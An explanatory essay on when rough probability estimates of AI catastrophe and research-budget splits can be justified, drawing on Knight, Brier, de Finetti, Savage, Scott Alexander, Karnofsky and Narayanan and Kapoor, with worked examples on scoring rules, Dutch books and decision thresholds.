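# Rough Numbers About AI Risk: When Probability Estimates and Shares of Research Effort Can Be Justified

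## What a rough number about AI risk claims

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often put numbers on them. The best known is P(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That term usually covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Research planners use another kind of number when they decide how much money, staff or computing power to give each line of work. Neither kind is well supported. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that there is little data or detailed theory for assessing these risks, and policymakers often rely on experts' best guesses.

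Here are two statements, both invented and both typical:

- "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%."
- "Divide the research effort 50/30/20 between these three lines."

The 10% statement may be a claim about the world, like "this die has a one in six chance of landing on a six", or a claim about how confident the speaker is. Probably most people who say such things mean to describe their own confidence, and many listeners think they are describing the world.

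The 50/30/20 split is a recommendation, and probabilities alone can't justify it. Even if the three lines of work address three different routes to catastrophe, and the speaker thinks those routes carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the danger, the split doesn't follow. Money may do the least to reduce the largest danger, and another danger may already have so many researchers working on it that one more would add little. Choosing a split also requires judging how bad each outcome would be, which is a question of values.

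Even the simpler statement leaves a lot unspecified. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for harms that don't allow recovery. If one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another puts the risk of existential harm at 10%, they disagree a great deal. Many experts give no time frame, and many don't say whether they assume that governments and companies will carry on as they are or that people will notice the danger and act on it. A 10% estimate that assumes a strong public response implies a far more dangerous technology than one that assumes no response. Published estimates run from 0 to 99.9%, and some unknown part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. They could fix this by stating their definitions, time frame and assumptions in a sentence or two.

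### Five things a number can be

The least controversial kind of number is a measured frequency. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used bursting champagne bottles as an example of something that is hardly a hazard, because the proportion that burst is known and nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a cost. A producer who counts 30 burst bottles in 1,000 has a frequency of 3%. He is wrong if he miscounted, and he will also go wrong if he applies the 3% to bottles from a different glassworks.

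That second error concerns the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This doesn't show that the climate of the Philippines was healthier, because soldiers are a selected group, while the general population mixes ages and occupations with very different death rates. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what the past cases are. Knight notes that one can always form a class "if the bars are let down", and candidates here include new technologies in general and encounters between humans and Neanderthals, each of which gives a different frequency.

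A number may also be the output of a model. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives this century, a 40% chance that it then has aims its makers did not intend, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it in time, and multiply them: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. The result is wrong if the arithmetic or an input is wrong, or if catastrophe can happen in a way the model leaves out. Models in established science can also be wrong. The statistician David Spiegelhalter's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (*Scientific American*, 2024) discusses the British trial of the steroid dexamethasone on more than 6,000 Covid patients. Among patients on ventilators, the analysis gave a probability of 0.0001 of seeing so large a difference in deaths if the drug did nothing. That figure assumes that patients' outcomes are independent and that everyone in a group has the same underlying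 chance of survival, and neither is true. The effect was so strong that better assumptions would hardly have changed the conclusion. A model of AI catastrophe has no comparably strong effect to make up for wrong assumptions.

A rough number can also express a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 0.7 sure that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. A dry day wouldn't prove her wrong, just as a century without an AI catastrophe wouldn't refute the person who said 10%. Credences can still be criticized. Someone who gives 10% to human extinction from AI and 5% to AI catastrophe of any sort contradicts himself, because extinction is a catastrophe. A speaker may also have ignored evidence he has, or have a long record of being sure and mistaken.

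Fourth, a number may be an input to a decision, typically through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. By this calculation, a precaution that costs $50 and removes the danger is worth buying, as it would be at any probability above 5%. That 5% is the decision threshold, the point where the better choice changes. If the evidence actually supported 20%, the precaution would still be worth buying, but if it supported 3%, the buyer would have wasted money. As an input to a decision, then, a number is wrong when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and quite large errors can be harmless if they don't cross it.

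An input also doesn't have to equal anyone's credence. The LessWrong post *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* illustrates this with betting prices. People pay more for insurance than their credence in a fire would justify, because they dislike risk. A bet that pays out only if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to anyone, because no one would be alive to collect, so its price would be zero however likely traders thought extinction was.

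Last, a number may be a signal of concern. The Doomsday Clock, which shows how many minutes or seconds humanity is from midnight, is a familiar example. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that the clock worked because everybody took it as a plea to politicians to reverse course, not as a probability. Someone who says "10%" can likewise mean that they are seriously worried and that others should be too. Such a signal misleads if the speaker isn't worried, or if the listener mistakes it for a measurement. But words can mislead too. In 1961 American military staff gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, and the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The invasion went ahead and failed. Spiegelhalter uses the story to argue for numbers, and it is a decent argument even for crude ones.

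The same figure can be used in several of these roles. For example, a researcher gives a credence in an interview, a journalist reports it as a finding, and a planner later uses it in a calculation.

### Grading a credence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives many days a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70% of them. Checking calibration therefore requires a series of forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts contained real information, but the probabilities were spread much too widely and needed adjusting.

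A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcome is in. Brier's remains the standard one. For a yes-or-no event, write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the gap:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.7 for rain, followed by rain, scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds a matching term for "no rain", which doubles these figures, so that his scale runs from 0 to 2.)

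Brier squared the errors so that forecasters would have no reason to announce a probability they didn't believe. Suppose a forecaster is 0.7 sure of rain but announces certainty to look decisive. She has a 0.7 chance of scoring 0 and a 0.3 chance of scoring 1, so her expected score is 0.30. If she announces 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other announcement gives a lower one.

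Under the same scoring rule, if the century passes without an AI catastrophe, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, so a safe outcome barely separates two forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. A catastrophe would separate them better, but either way there will be only one century to score. Anyone who wants to grade such a forecaster sooner has to look at how she did on other questions and argue that her skill on those carries over.

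### Risk and uncertainty

Knight is the writer people most often cite against numbers of this sort. He sorted probabilities into three types. We can calculate the first, such as the odds for a perfect die, and find the second, such as the chance of a house fire, by counting past cases. He called the third type estimates, and for these there is no valid basis for grouping the case with others. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, for example, faces a situation so nearly unique that no table of past cases will help him. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure, by calculation or counting, and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that we can't.

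AI catastrophe clearly belongs with the manufacturer's decision and not with the house fires. Knight's text still gives less support for ruling out the 10% than critics sometimes suggest. He thought counting and estimating differed in degree, since no two cases are perfectly alike and probably none is wholly without comparison. He insisted that the manufacturer does judge how likely he is to be right, and acts on this judgement as much as on the forecast itself. He even held that in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Measurement is useful because it allows similar cases to be pooled, so an insurer with thousands of houses can turn fires into a fixed cost. Nobody can pool human extinction with a thousand similar cases, so measuring its risk would not bring that advantage.

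But Knight doesn't fully support those who like numbers either. The same book calls it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. The 10% therefore fails his test if it is read as a claim about the world, but as a report of confidence it is the kind of estimate he thought everybody makes all the time.

Knight also saw a way to give such reports some backing. Instead of looking for similar situations, one can collect the same person's judgements across many situations and see how often they are right. This is essentially calibration, described almost thirty years before Brier's paper. Knight added the restriction that people trust a man's judgement within a more or less definite field. A good record on elections, or on next year's chip sales, supports a forecast about the end of civilisation only to the extent that the fields are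 similar.

Later writers widened the idea into deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the field, adds disagreement over which consequences to consider. Two researchers who dispute whether advanced AI would seek power at all disagree about the model. If they settle that, they may still differ on how likely such a system is to escape control. If they settle that too, one may think a permanent worldwide dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction while the other does not. The 10% addresses only the dispute about probability, while the 50/30/20 split depends on some answer to all three.

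### Chance and ignorance

Spiegelhalter asks an audience for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will land heads. They say 50–50. He flips it, looks, covers it, and asks again. People hesitate, then say 50–50 again, although the coin has already landed and they just don't know the result. They use the same number first for chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty, and then for their own ignorance, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty.

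Two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, because they know different things. In one of Knight's examples, an urn holds red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are present, while another knows that there are three reds to every black. If they have to bet on drawing red, the first must act as if the chance were 50% and the second as if it were 75%. Two AI researchers with different numbers may also differ only in what they know, in which case it is useful to compare their knowledge before their numbers.

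Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) suggest in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that engineers should call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Real estimates usually mix the two. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* points out that the wind on a building is random, but the engineer knows its statistics only from a limited record. A number about AI risk surely reflects mostly ignorance. The question of whether a given training method produces systems with unintended aims has an answer, and researchers might find it. The number also reflects some chance, such as who holds office at a critical moment or which accident comes first. So an estimate of 10% should be unstable, unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, which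 stay the same however long one studies the wheel. A person who says 10% about AI this year could reasonably say 2% or 40% after a few good experiments.

Spiegelhalter does not think there is a true value for the 10% to match. He accepts that roulette wheels, gas molecules and the inheritance of genes have something close to objective probabilities, but he considers nearly every other probability a judgement based on assumptions. He credits the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist", though he concludes that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that this "as if" is confusing, because de Finetti rejected only the idea of probability as an objective property of the world. The disagreement makes little difference to AI risk, because on either account nobody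 can check the 10% against a true value. Critics have to assess the evidence, the reasoning and the forecaster's record instead.

Two easily confused questions remain: whether a person may give a number at all without the data and theory that normally support one, and, if so, how precise that number may be. Even in structural engineering, where the data are far better, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) hold that incomplete knowledge rules out stating a failure probability as "a crisp number", and they recommend ranges or distributions instead. Someone might have good grounds for putting the probability of AI catastrophe between 1% and 50%, but none for preferring 10% to 12%.

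## The argument that every decision already implies a probability

Governments have to decide whether to require safety tests for advanced AI before anyone can measure the danger. If a government puts the decision off until the evidence improves, its citizens live without the tests in the meantime, just as if it had rejected them. Decision analysts, who study how people should choose when they are unsure, build a defence of rough numbers on this fact. Their argument has four premises:

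1. Somebody has to choose.
2. Doing nothing is one of the choices.
3. Anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if she had given each possible outcome a probability.
4. Other people can check and correct a probability that she states, but not one that stays hidden in her choices.

If all four hold, people who refuse to give a probability for AI risk still act on one, and nobody can see what it is.

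The first two premises are hard to dispute when applied to people who hold office or control a budget. The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in the 1920s that even someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. But the premises don't hold for everybody. A guest who is asked for her P(doom) at a dinner party may face no choice that depends on it, and she can reasonably answer that she doesn't know.

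### Bets that lose whatever happens

The third premise goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, who independently connected credences with betting. De Finetti's *Foresight*, first published in French in 1937, defines a person's probability for an event as the price she considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone with a credence of 0.2 should be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 for $20.

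Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that her country passes an AI licensing law this year, a 30% chance that it passes one next year instead, and a 40% chance that it passes one in either year. None of these figures looks odd. A bookmaker who knows nothing about politics sells her two tickets, one for $20 that pays $100 if the law passes this year and one for $30 that pays $100 if it passes next year. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from her for $40 that pays $100 if the law passes in either year.

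| Her gain or loss on each ticket | Law passes this year | Law passes next year | No law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This year", bought for $20 | +$80 | −$20 | −$20 |
| "Next year", bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 | −$30 |
| "Either year", sold for $40 | −$60 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. She accepted one because she priced the first two tickets together differently from the third, though they are worth exactly the same. Credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is the case exactly when they follow the ordinary rules of probability. Her prices broke the rule that if two events can't both happen, their chances must add up to the chance that one or the other happens.

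She could of course send the bookmaker away. Her figures would still contradict each other, though, and they would cause trouble in any plan that used all of them. Ramsey himself came to put less weight on what goes on in the bettor's head. Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note he wrote in 1929, gave up his earlier psychological account and described probability as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximize expected utility. (Utility is the value of an outcome to the person choosing, on a scale where a sure 50 is exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing.)

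The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the argument its fullest form. Savage (1954) started from a person's preferences between acts and required them to satisfy a list of postulates. One postulate is that she can rank all the acts in a single order. Another is the sure-thing principle: if she would prefer one act to another whether she learned that an event will happen or that it won't, she should prefer that act before she learns which. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the postulates chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

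The same approach can be used to work out someone's credence from their choices. Suppose the forecaster can choose between winning $100 if the licensing law passes within two years and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers to bet on the law if only one ball is red, and on the urn if 99 are. If she switches at 45 red balls, her credence that the law will pass in that time is about 0.45, even though she never had to state a probability.

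Savage later recalled that he wrote *The Foundations of Statistics* to give existing statistics a better justification, "without having any urgent practical consequences". He came to think only afterwards that the idea could lead to important advances. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he added that he would now supplement the postulates with less formal arguments that lead to the same conclusion.

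### What consistency leaves open

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. If one person gives AI catastrophe 0.1% and its absence 99.9%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, no bookmaker can use either person's probabilities to construct bets that guarantee them a loss. At least one of them has probably misread the evidence, but we can't tell which from the Dutch book argument.

Savage's theorem also applies only to people who satisfy his postulates, and it shows only that they choose as if they assigned probabilities and maximized expected utility. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to the way most people eat roughly a set number of calories a day, as if they were counting, though hardly any of them count. But in *Bayesian Mindset* he doubts that real people behave even as if they maximized expected utility, and experimenters have often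 found people violating Savage's postulates. A parliament that pays for asteroid tracking and ignores AI probably has no existing probability of AI catastrophe for an analyst to uncover. An analyst who produces one is making a new estimate, which may well be worth doing.

The urn method also fails for catastrophes, for the same reason that betting prices do. The forecaster couldn't spend the $100 if civilization collapsed, so she will choose the urn no matter how likely she thinks a collapse is.

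The most doubtful postulate in the case of AI is the one that requires the forecaster to rank every pair of options. When she compares the urn with a bet that AI will lead to a worldwide dictatorship by 2100, she may prefer the bet if the urn has two red balls and the urn if it has 60, but have no preference anywhere in between. If she found the two options equally good, adding $1 to the urn prize would make her choose the urn, but it probably wouldn't. People facing deep uncertainty are often in this position.

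Defenders of the argument can point out that she must pick something anyway, but if she picks without a preference, her pick doesn't reveal a credence of 0.3 or any other figure. Over a series of choices, she could give away a dollar for nothing by swapping the urn ticket with the extra dollar for the dictatorship ticket, and then swapping that for the plain urn ticket. She can avoid this by remembering what she held before, which doesn't require a precise credence. A range of probabilities describes her state of mind better than a single probability does, although she then needs a further rule for choosing with it.

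Other critics reject the whole framework. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* argues that these theorems don't fully cover a situation as complex as Einstein's, and that they often permit reasoning that isn't Bayesian (Bayesians hold that all beliefs can be expressed as probabilities). *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes a different procedure, in which people think up possible actions and criticize them, repeating this roughly in proportion to the stakes, until only one action survives. Many good decisions are made this way, which shows that people can choose carefully without multiplying any numbers. But a deadline can arrive while two options remain. And if the remaining objection to safety tests is that they cost too much when the danger is so unlikely, the critics will have to discuss how unlikely it is.

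### Made-up numbers against intuition

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a more practical case for writing the number down in a 2013 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He describes a workshop where an instructor asked a student to suppose that his computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. The student refused because he would be making the number up. When asked whether a sandwich was probably poisoned, he asked which sandwich. Alexander replies that even an invented 5% reflects the fact that computers seldom break in any given month. If the real figure is 20%, the guess is still much better than treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely.

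Almost all people who object to numbers on AI risk are less stubborn than this student. They usually think that informed judgement does better than invented arithmetic, and Alexander answers them with the mammogram problem. In the usual version, 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, while about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women test positive too. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%, but most doctors put it at about 80%.

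Suppose the doctor has forgotten how common breast cancer is and guesses 5%, five times the true rate. The same calculation gives her 30%, which is still poor, though far better than 80%. But if she guesses 0.1%, she gets 0.8%, which is proportionally about as far below the correct answer as the intuitive 80% is above it, and could lead her to send a sick woman home. Alexander claims only that an invented number gives a better answer than intuition if it is off by less than a factor of ten.

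The mammogram problem is a favorable case for made-up numbers. Researchers have measured two of the three inputs, so the doctor has to guess only one, and nobody disputes how to combine them. Someone who estimates AI risk has to guess every input, and people disagree about how to combine them. The example shows that arithmetic can get a useful answer from a bad guess when the rest of the problem is well understood, but people sometimes conclude much more from it.

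Alexander doesn't claim much more. He recommends made-up models as a second opinion because they go wrong in different ways from intuition, and he warns that calculation can lead to "giving everything you own to a crazy cult", a mistake that intuition is good at preventing. In the comments he agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. One commenter had pointed out that if someone says his computer has "a fairly small chance" of breaking, listeners understand that he hasn't looked into it, but if he says 0.05, they may think the number came from a technical manual.

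Karnofsky, who calls himself an enthusiastic advocate of this way of thinking, describes how to do it. The first step is to turn an opinion into something observable, so that "this bill is bad for America" becomes, say, "this bill will cause a recession, a debt crisis or high inflation within two years". The next is to give that a probability and say how much each outcome matters. To find the probability, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and asks at what price he would buy or sell it. He wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars going on sale by 2030, or sell it for $20, so his probability is between 20% and 80%, and he would start from 50%. Starting from 50% is odd because it discards the range, which holds most of what he has learned. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, suggested quoting both prices, reasoning that a forecaster who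 quotes a wider gap is claiming to have less information.

Karnofsky hopes the larger benefit will be helping people tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He quotes a US House debate in which one member spoke of families in need and another of "garnishing the wages of future generations", and he couldn't work out whether they differed over the effects of the spending or over whom they cared about. Arguments about AI have the same problem. If two officials both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about safety tests, their disagreement comes from something other than that probability. Karnofsky admits that the method has "a thin track record" and can lead people to neglect reasons they find hard to express as predictions, such as a hunch that an unusual management structure will go wrong somehow.

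### Probabilities for events that happen once

Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first argues that percentages express likelihood more precisely than words. If engineers can say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, somebody will want to know whether that is as unlikely as reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy. An answer of "about 5%" would make this clear. A percentage scale has a hundred steps, while ordinary English has perhaps half a dozen that people reliably tell apart.

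He also denies that a number has to show how much the person giving it knows. You would give heads a 50% chance with a fair coin, and also with a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. Listeners who care about the evidence behind the figure can ask for it, just as they would if someone answered "no". That is harder when they hear the number from a journalist or a minister and can't question the person who gave it.

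Alexander argues that some probability estimates are better than others, and his example is Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on their figures will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a figure the chance of impeachment. This argument depends on a long record of similar questions, which AI catastrophe lacks. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics or Mars, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

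Alexander's weakest claim is that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls this insane, and the Dutch book shows what is wrong with it. Somebody equally ignorant about whether AI will destroy the world, leave it poorer but intact, or make it richer would have to give each outcome 50%. A bookmaker could then sell her a ticket on each outcome, each paying $100 if it happens, for a total of $150, even though only one ticket could pay out. Ignorance alone can't determine a probability, because the number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. This doesn't undermine Alexander's main point, since he brings up the 50% to show that nobody is really so ignorant. People know that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker, and that most technologies haven't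 destroyed the world.

All this only partly supports the fourth premise. Other people can immediately check a stated number for contradictions and ask for the reasons behind it. But for AI catastrophe, they can't check it against a series of outcomes. A number may even discourage checking if it makes a guess look like a finding. This is one reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to leave these estimates out of policy.

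### The probability at which the choice changes

A commenter on Alexander's 2013 post argued that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to show how the conclusion changes when the numbers do. For a simple precaution this takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the loss that the precaution removes. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth taking if C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

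p > C / (rL)

Suppose that a programme of safety tests costs $1 billion, that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, and that the tests would reduce that loss by a tenth. The decision threshold is then a probability of 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The tests save an expected $5 billion at a probability of 5% and $25 billion at 25%, so two experts who give these estimates should both support the tests. At 0.1%, the tests save an expected $100 million, which is less than they cost. A disagreement between experts therefore affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 1%, as 0.1% and 5% do.

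Alexander says that space agencies would act differently on a 5% chance of reaching Mars than on a 25% chance. Whether such a gap matters depends on the available options. Suppose a more thorough programme cost $10 billion and removed a fifth of the loss. It would cost $9 billion more than the cheap one and remove another $100 billion of the loss, so it would be better only if the probability were above 9%. The expert who said 25% should then prefer the thorough programme, while the one who said 5% should prefer the cheap one.

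Some choices don't depend on p. If two precautions cost the same and the budget covers only one, the one with the larger r is better whatever p is. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* imagined a policymaker who hears that some action would cut the chance of a disaster from 27.45% to 13.725%. The commenter wrote that she wants to halve the chance whatever it is, and has no use for the figures. That is right as long as she is choosing among ways to reduce the same risk, but she needs some idea of p to compare them with building a new hospital.

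A government that turns the tests down may still put the risk above 1%. Its advisers may think that the tests would remove only a thousandth of the loss. That would raise the threshold to 100%, and no probability could justify the expense. Or they may put the loss much lower than $1,000 billion. The refusal shows at most that the government acts as if p × r × L were smaller than C. So the claim that every decision implies a probability is too strong. Most decisions imply only a limit on a product of several quantities, and people may disagree about any of them.

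The same example shows when more research is worth paying for. Suppose a planner whose credence is 5% is about to buy the tests when a team offers her a study that she thinks is equally likely to move her credence to 0.1% or to 9.9%. (The two must average 5%, or she should already have changed her mind.) At 9.9% she still buys the tests, so the study makes no difference. At 0.1% she keeps her $1 billion and gives up protection worth $100 million, which leaves her $900 million better off. She has a one in two chance of this gain, so she should pay up to $450 million for the study, an amount decision analysts call the value of information.

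A study that could only move her estimate to 4% or 6% would be worth nothing to this decision, since she would buy the tests either way. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming would be worth at most $950 million, the cost of the tests multiplied by the 95% chance that she doesn't need them. The information would be worth more if bad news would lead her to adopt a stronger measure, and less if she had to go without tests while waiting for the results.

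### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Rough numbers were good enough for the safety tests because the threshold was 1%, and people can form some opinion about whether a risk is above or below that. If the loss is a million million times larger, the threshold drops to 0.000000000001%, and nobody can tell whether a risk is above or below it. Almost any story about the end of the world then seems to justify almost any precaution. This objection is called Pascal's wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to live as if God exists. In a variant called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet in return for an impossibly large favour.

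The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that as many as 10⁵² people could live in the future. He argued that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by an immeasurably small amount is worth more than a billion lives. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody can know whether a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it the best gift in history, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless.

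In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, his 2015 reply, Alexander argues that people have to check very small probabilities against common sense too. He imagines that a scientist is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite strikes him, terrorists blow him up, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice, among other coincidences. Alexander puts the probability of all this at roughly 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives a donation to safety research a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping is claiming that it is less likely to help than this whole series of events is to happen.

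This is a good answer to Matthews, but it makes the wager harder to resist, because it removes the tiny probabilities that would have cancelled the enormous stakes. Alexander more or less accepts this. He says that people who trust arithmetic must expect to reach some strange conclusions, and that the same reasoning applies to asteroid impacts, whose probability astronomers know fairly well. He also says that the AI risk movement seldom uses the argument and doesn't depend on it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to reducing existential risk, and admitted that he couldn't justify the limit.

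Other replies put limits on the arithmetic. Karnofsky thinks many small figures are "modesty probabilities", meaning that people say 1% because they don't trust themselves to go lower, even if they privately find the event almost impossible. He considers it debatable how far to act on such a figure, but thinks it shouldn't be treated as an estimate. A commenter on Alexander's 2013 post suggested distrusting any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below 1 in 10,000. This is a sensible warning but fails as a strict rule, because someone could split a 1% risk into a thousand separate routes, each below the cutoff, and then ignore them all.

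One could also deny that value grows without limit. Savage's full set of postulates implies an upper limit on utility, so people who rely on his theorem can't also appeal to unlimited stakes, though the limit may still be very high. And with probabilities this small, someone can always make up an opposite story, in which the precaution causes the disaster, and nobody has grounds for calling that story less likely.

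This matters a great deal for individual donors but little for a government that puts the risk at 5% and thinks its tests would remove a tenth of it, because people deal with numbers like these when they insure a house. In Matthews's example, the tiny number is the difference that one gift of $1,000 makes to the probability of catastrophe, and even a donor who is sure that the risk is 10% still has to estimate that difference.

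## The argument that nothing supports these probabilities

A probability can be coherent and clearly stated and still have nothing behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that this is true of every figure that people have cited for human extinction from AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, to a theory, or to her own record.
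2. AI extinction has no comparable past cases.
3. No existing theory is good enough to yield its probability.
4. Nobody can show a record of forecasting that carries over to it.
5. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to them.
6. So governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than people on both sides often assume. They are worried about governments acting on these probabilities, for example by forbidding companies to publish their AI models because somebody put the risk at 10%. They don't mind academics making such forecasts, and they think companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. They also largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. A charity that divides its research budget using rough numbers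 is a private decision maker, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class and that the problem is worse for some events than for others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, and insurers can tolerate that. Choosing a reference class is harder for Greece leaving the euro. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has said that it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The choice is harder still for human extinction caused by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these indicates how likely anyone is to build an AI far more capable than humans,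 or to lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Some researchers have estimated the computing power required for human-level AI by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid model, and the estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

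Researchers have since tried to supply more theory. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely each scenario is, which should reduce the uncertainty somewhat. But it also says much of the uncertainty is likely to remain, because observing a model in the laboratory can't establish how it will behave elsewhere. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts of catastrophic AI risk still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the key quantities, and they usually express uncertainty by describing several scenarios without giving explicit probabilities. The third step of the argument has therefore held up so far.

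Even a good model could be mistaken, and no model can calculate the probability that it is itself mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for this are bound to be guessing. They are right, but the same point does more damage to low estimates than to high ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the calculation is much larger than the probability itself. The full probability of a catastrophe is

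P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that her argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is about one in a million, a thousand times her figure. Now suppose another argument gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that this argument is worthless, and no chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is still 5%.

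The most direct reply to the essay is *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, yet people have to think about how likely it is. She also describes forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 a *Foreign Policy* article said Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and two weeks before the invasion an Al Jazeera headline said it wouldn't. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast matched the evidence better than those articles did. Still, this was one question, and Russia had already seized Ukrainian territory in 2014. The forecasters could also watch troops gathering at the border, while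 people who forecast AI extinction have much less evidence to use.

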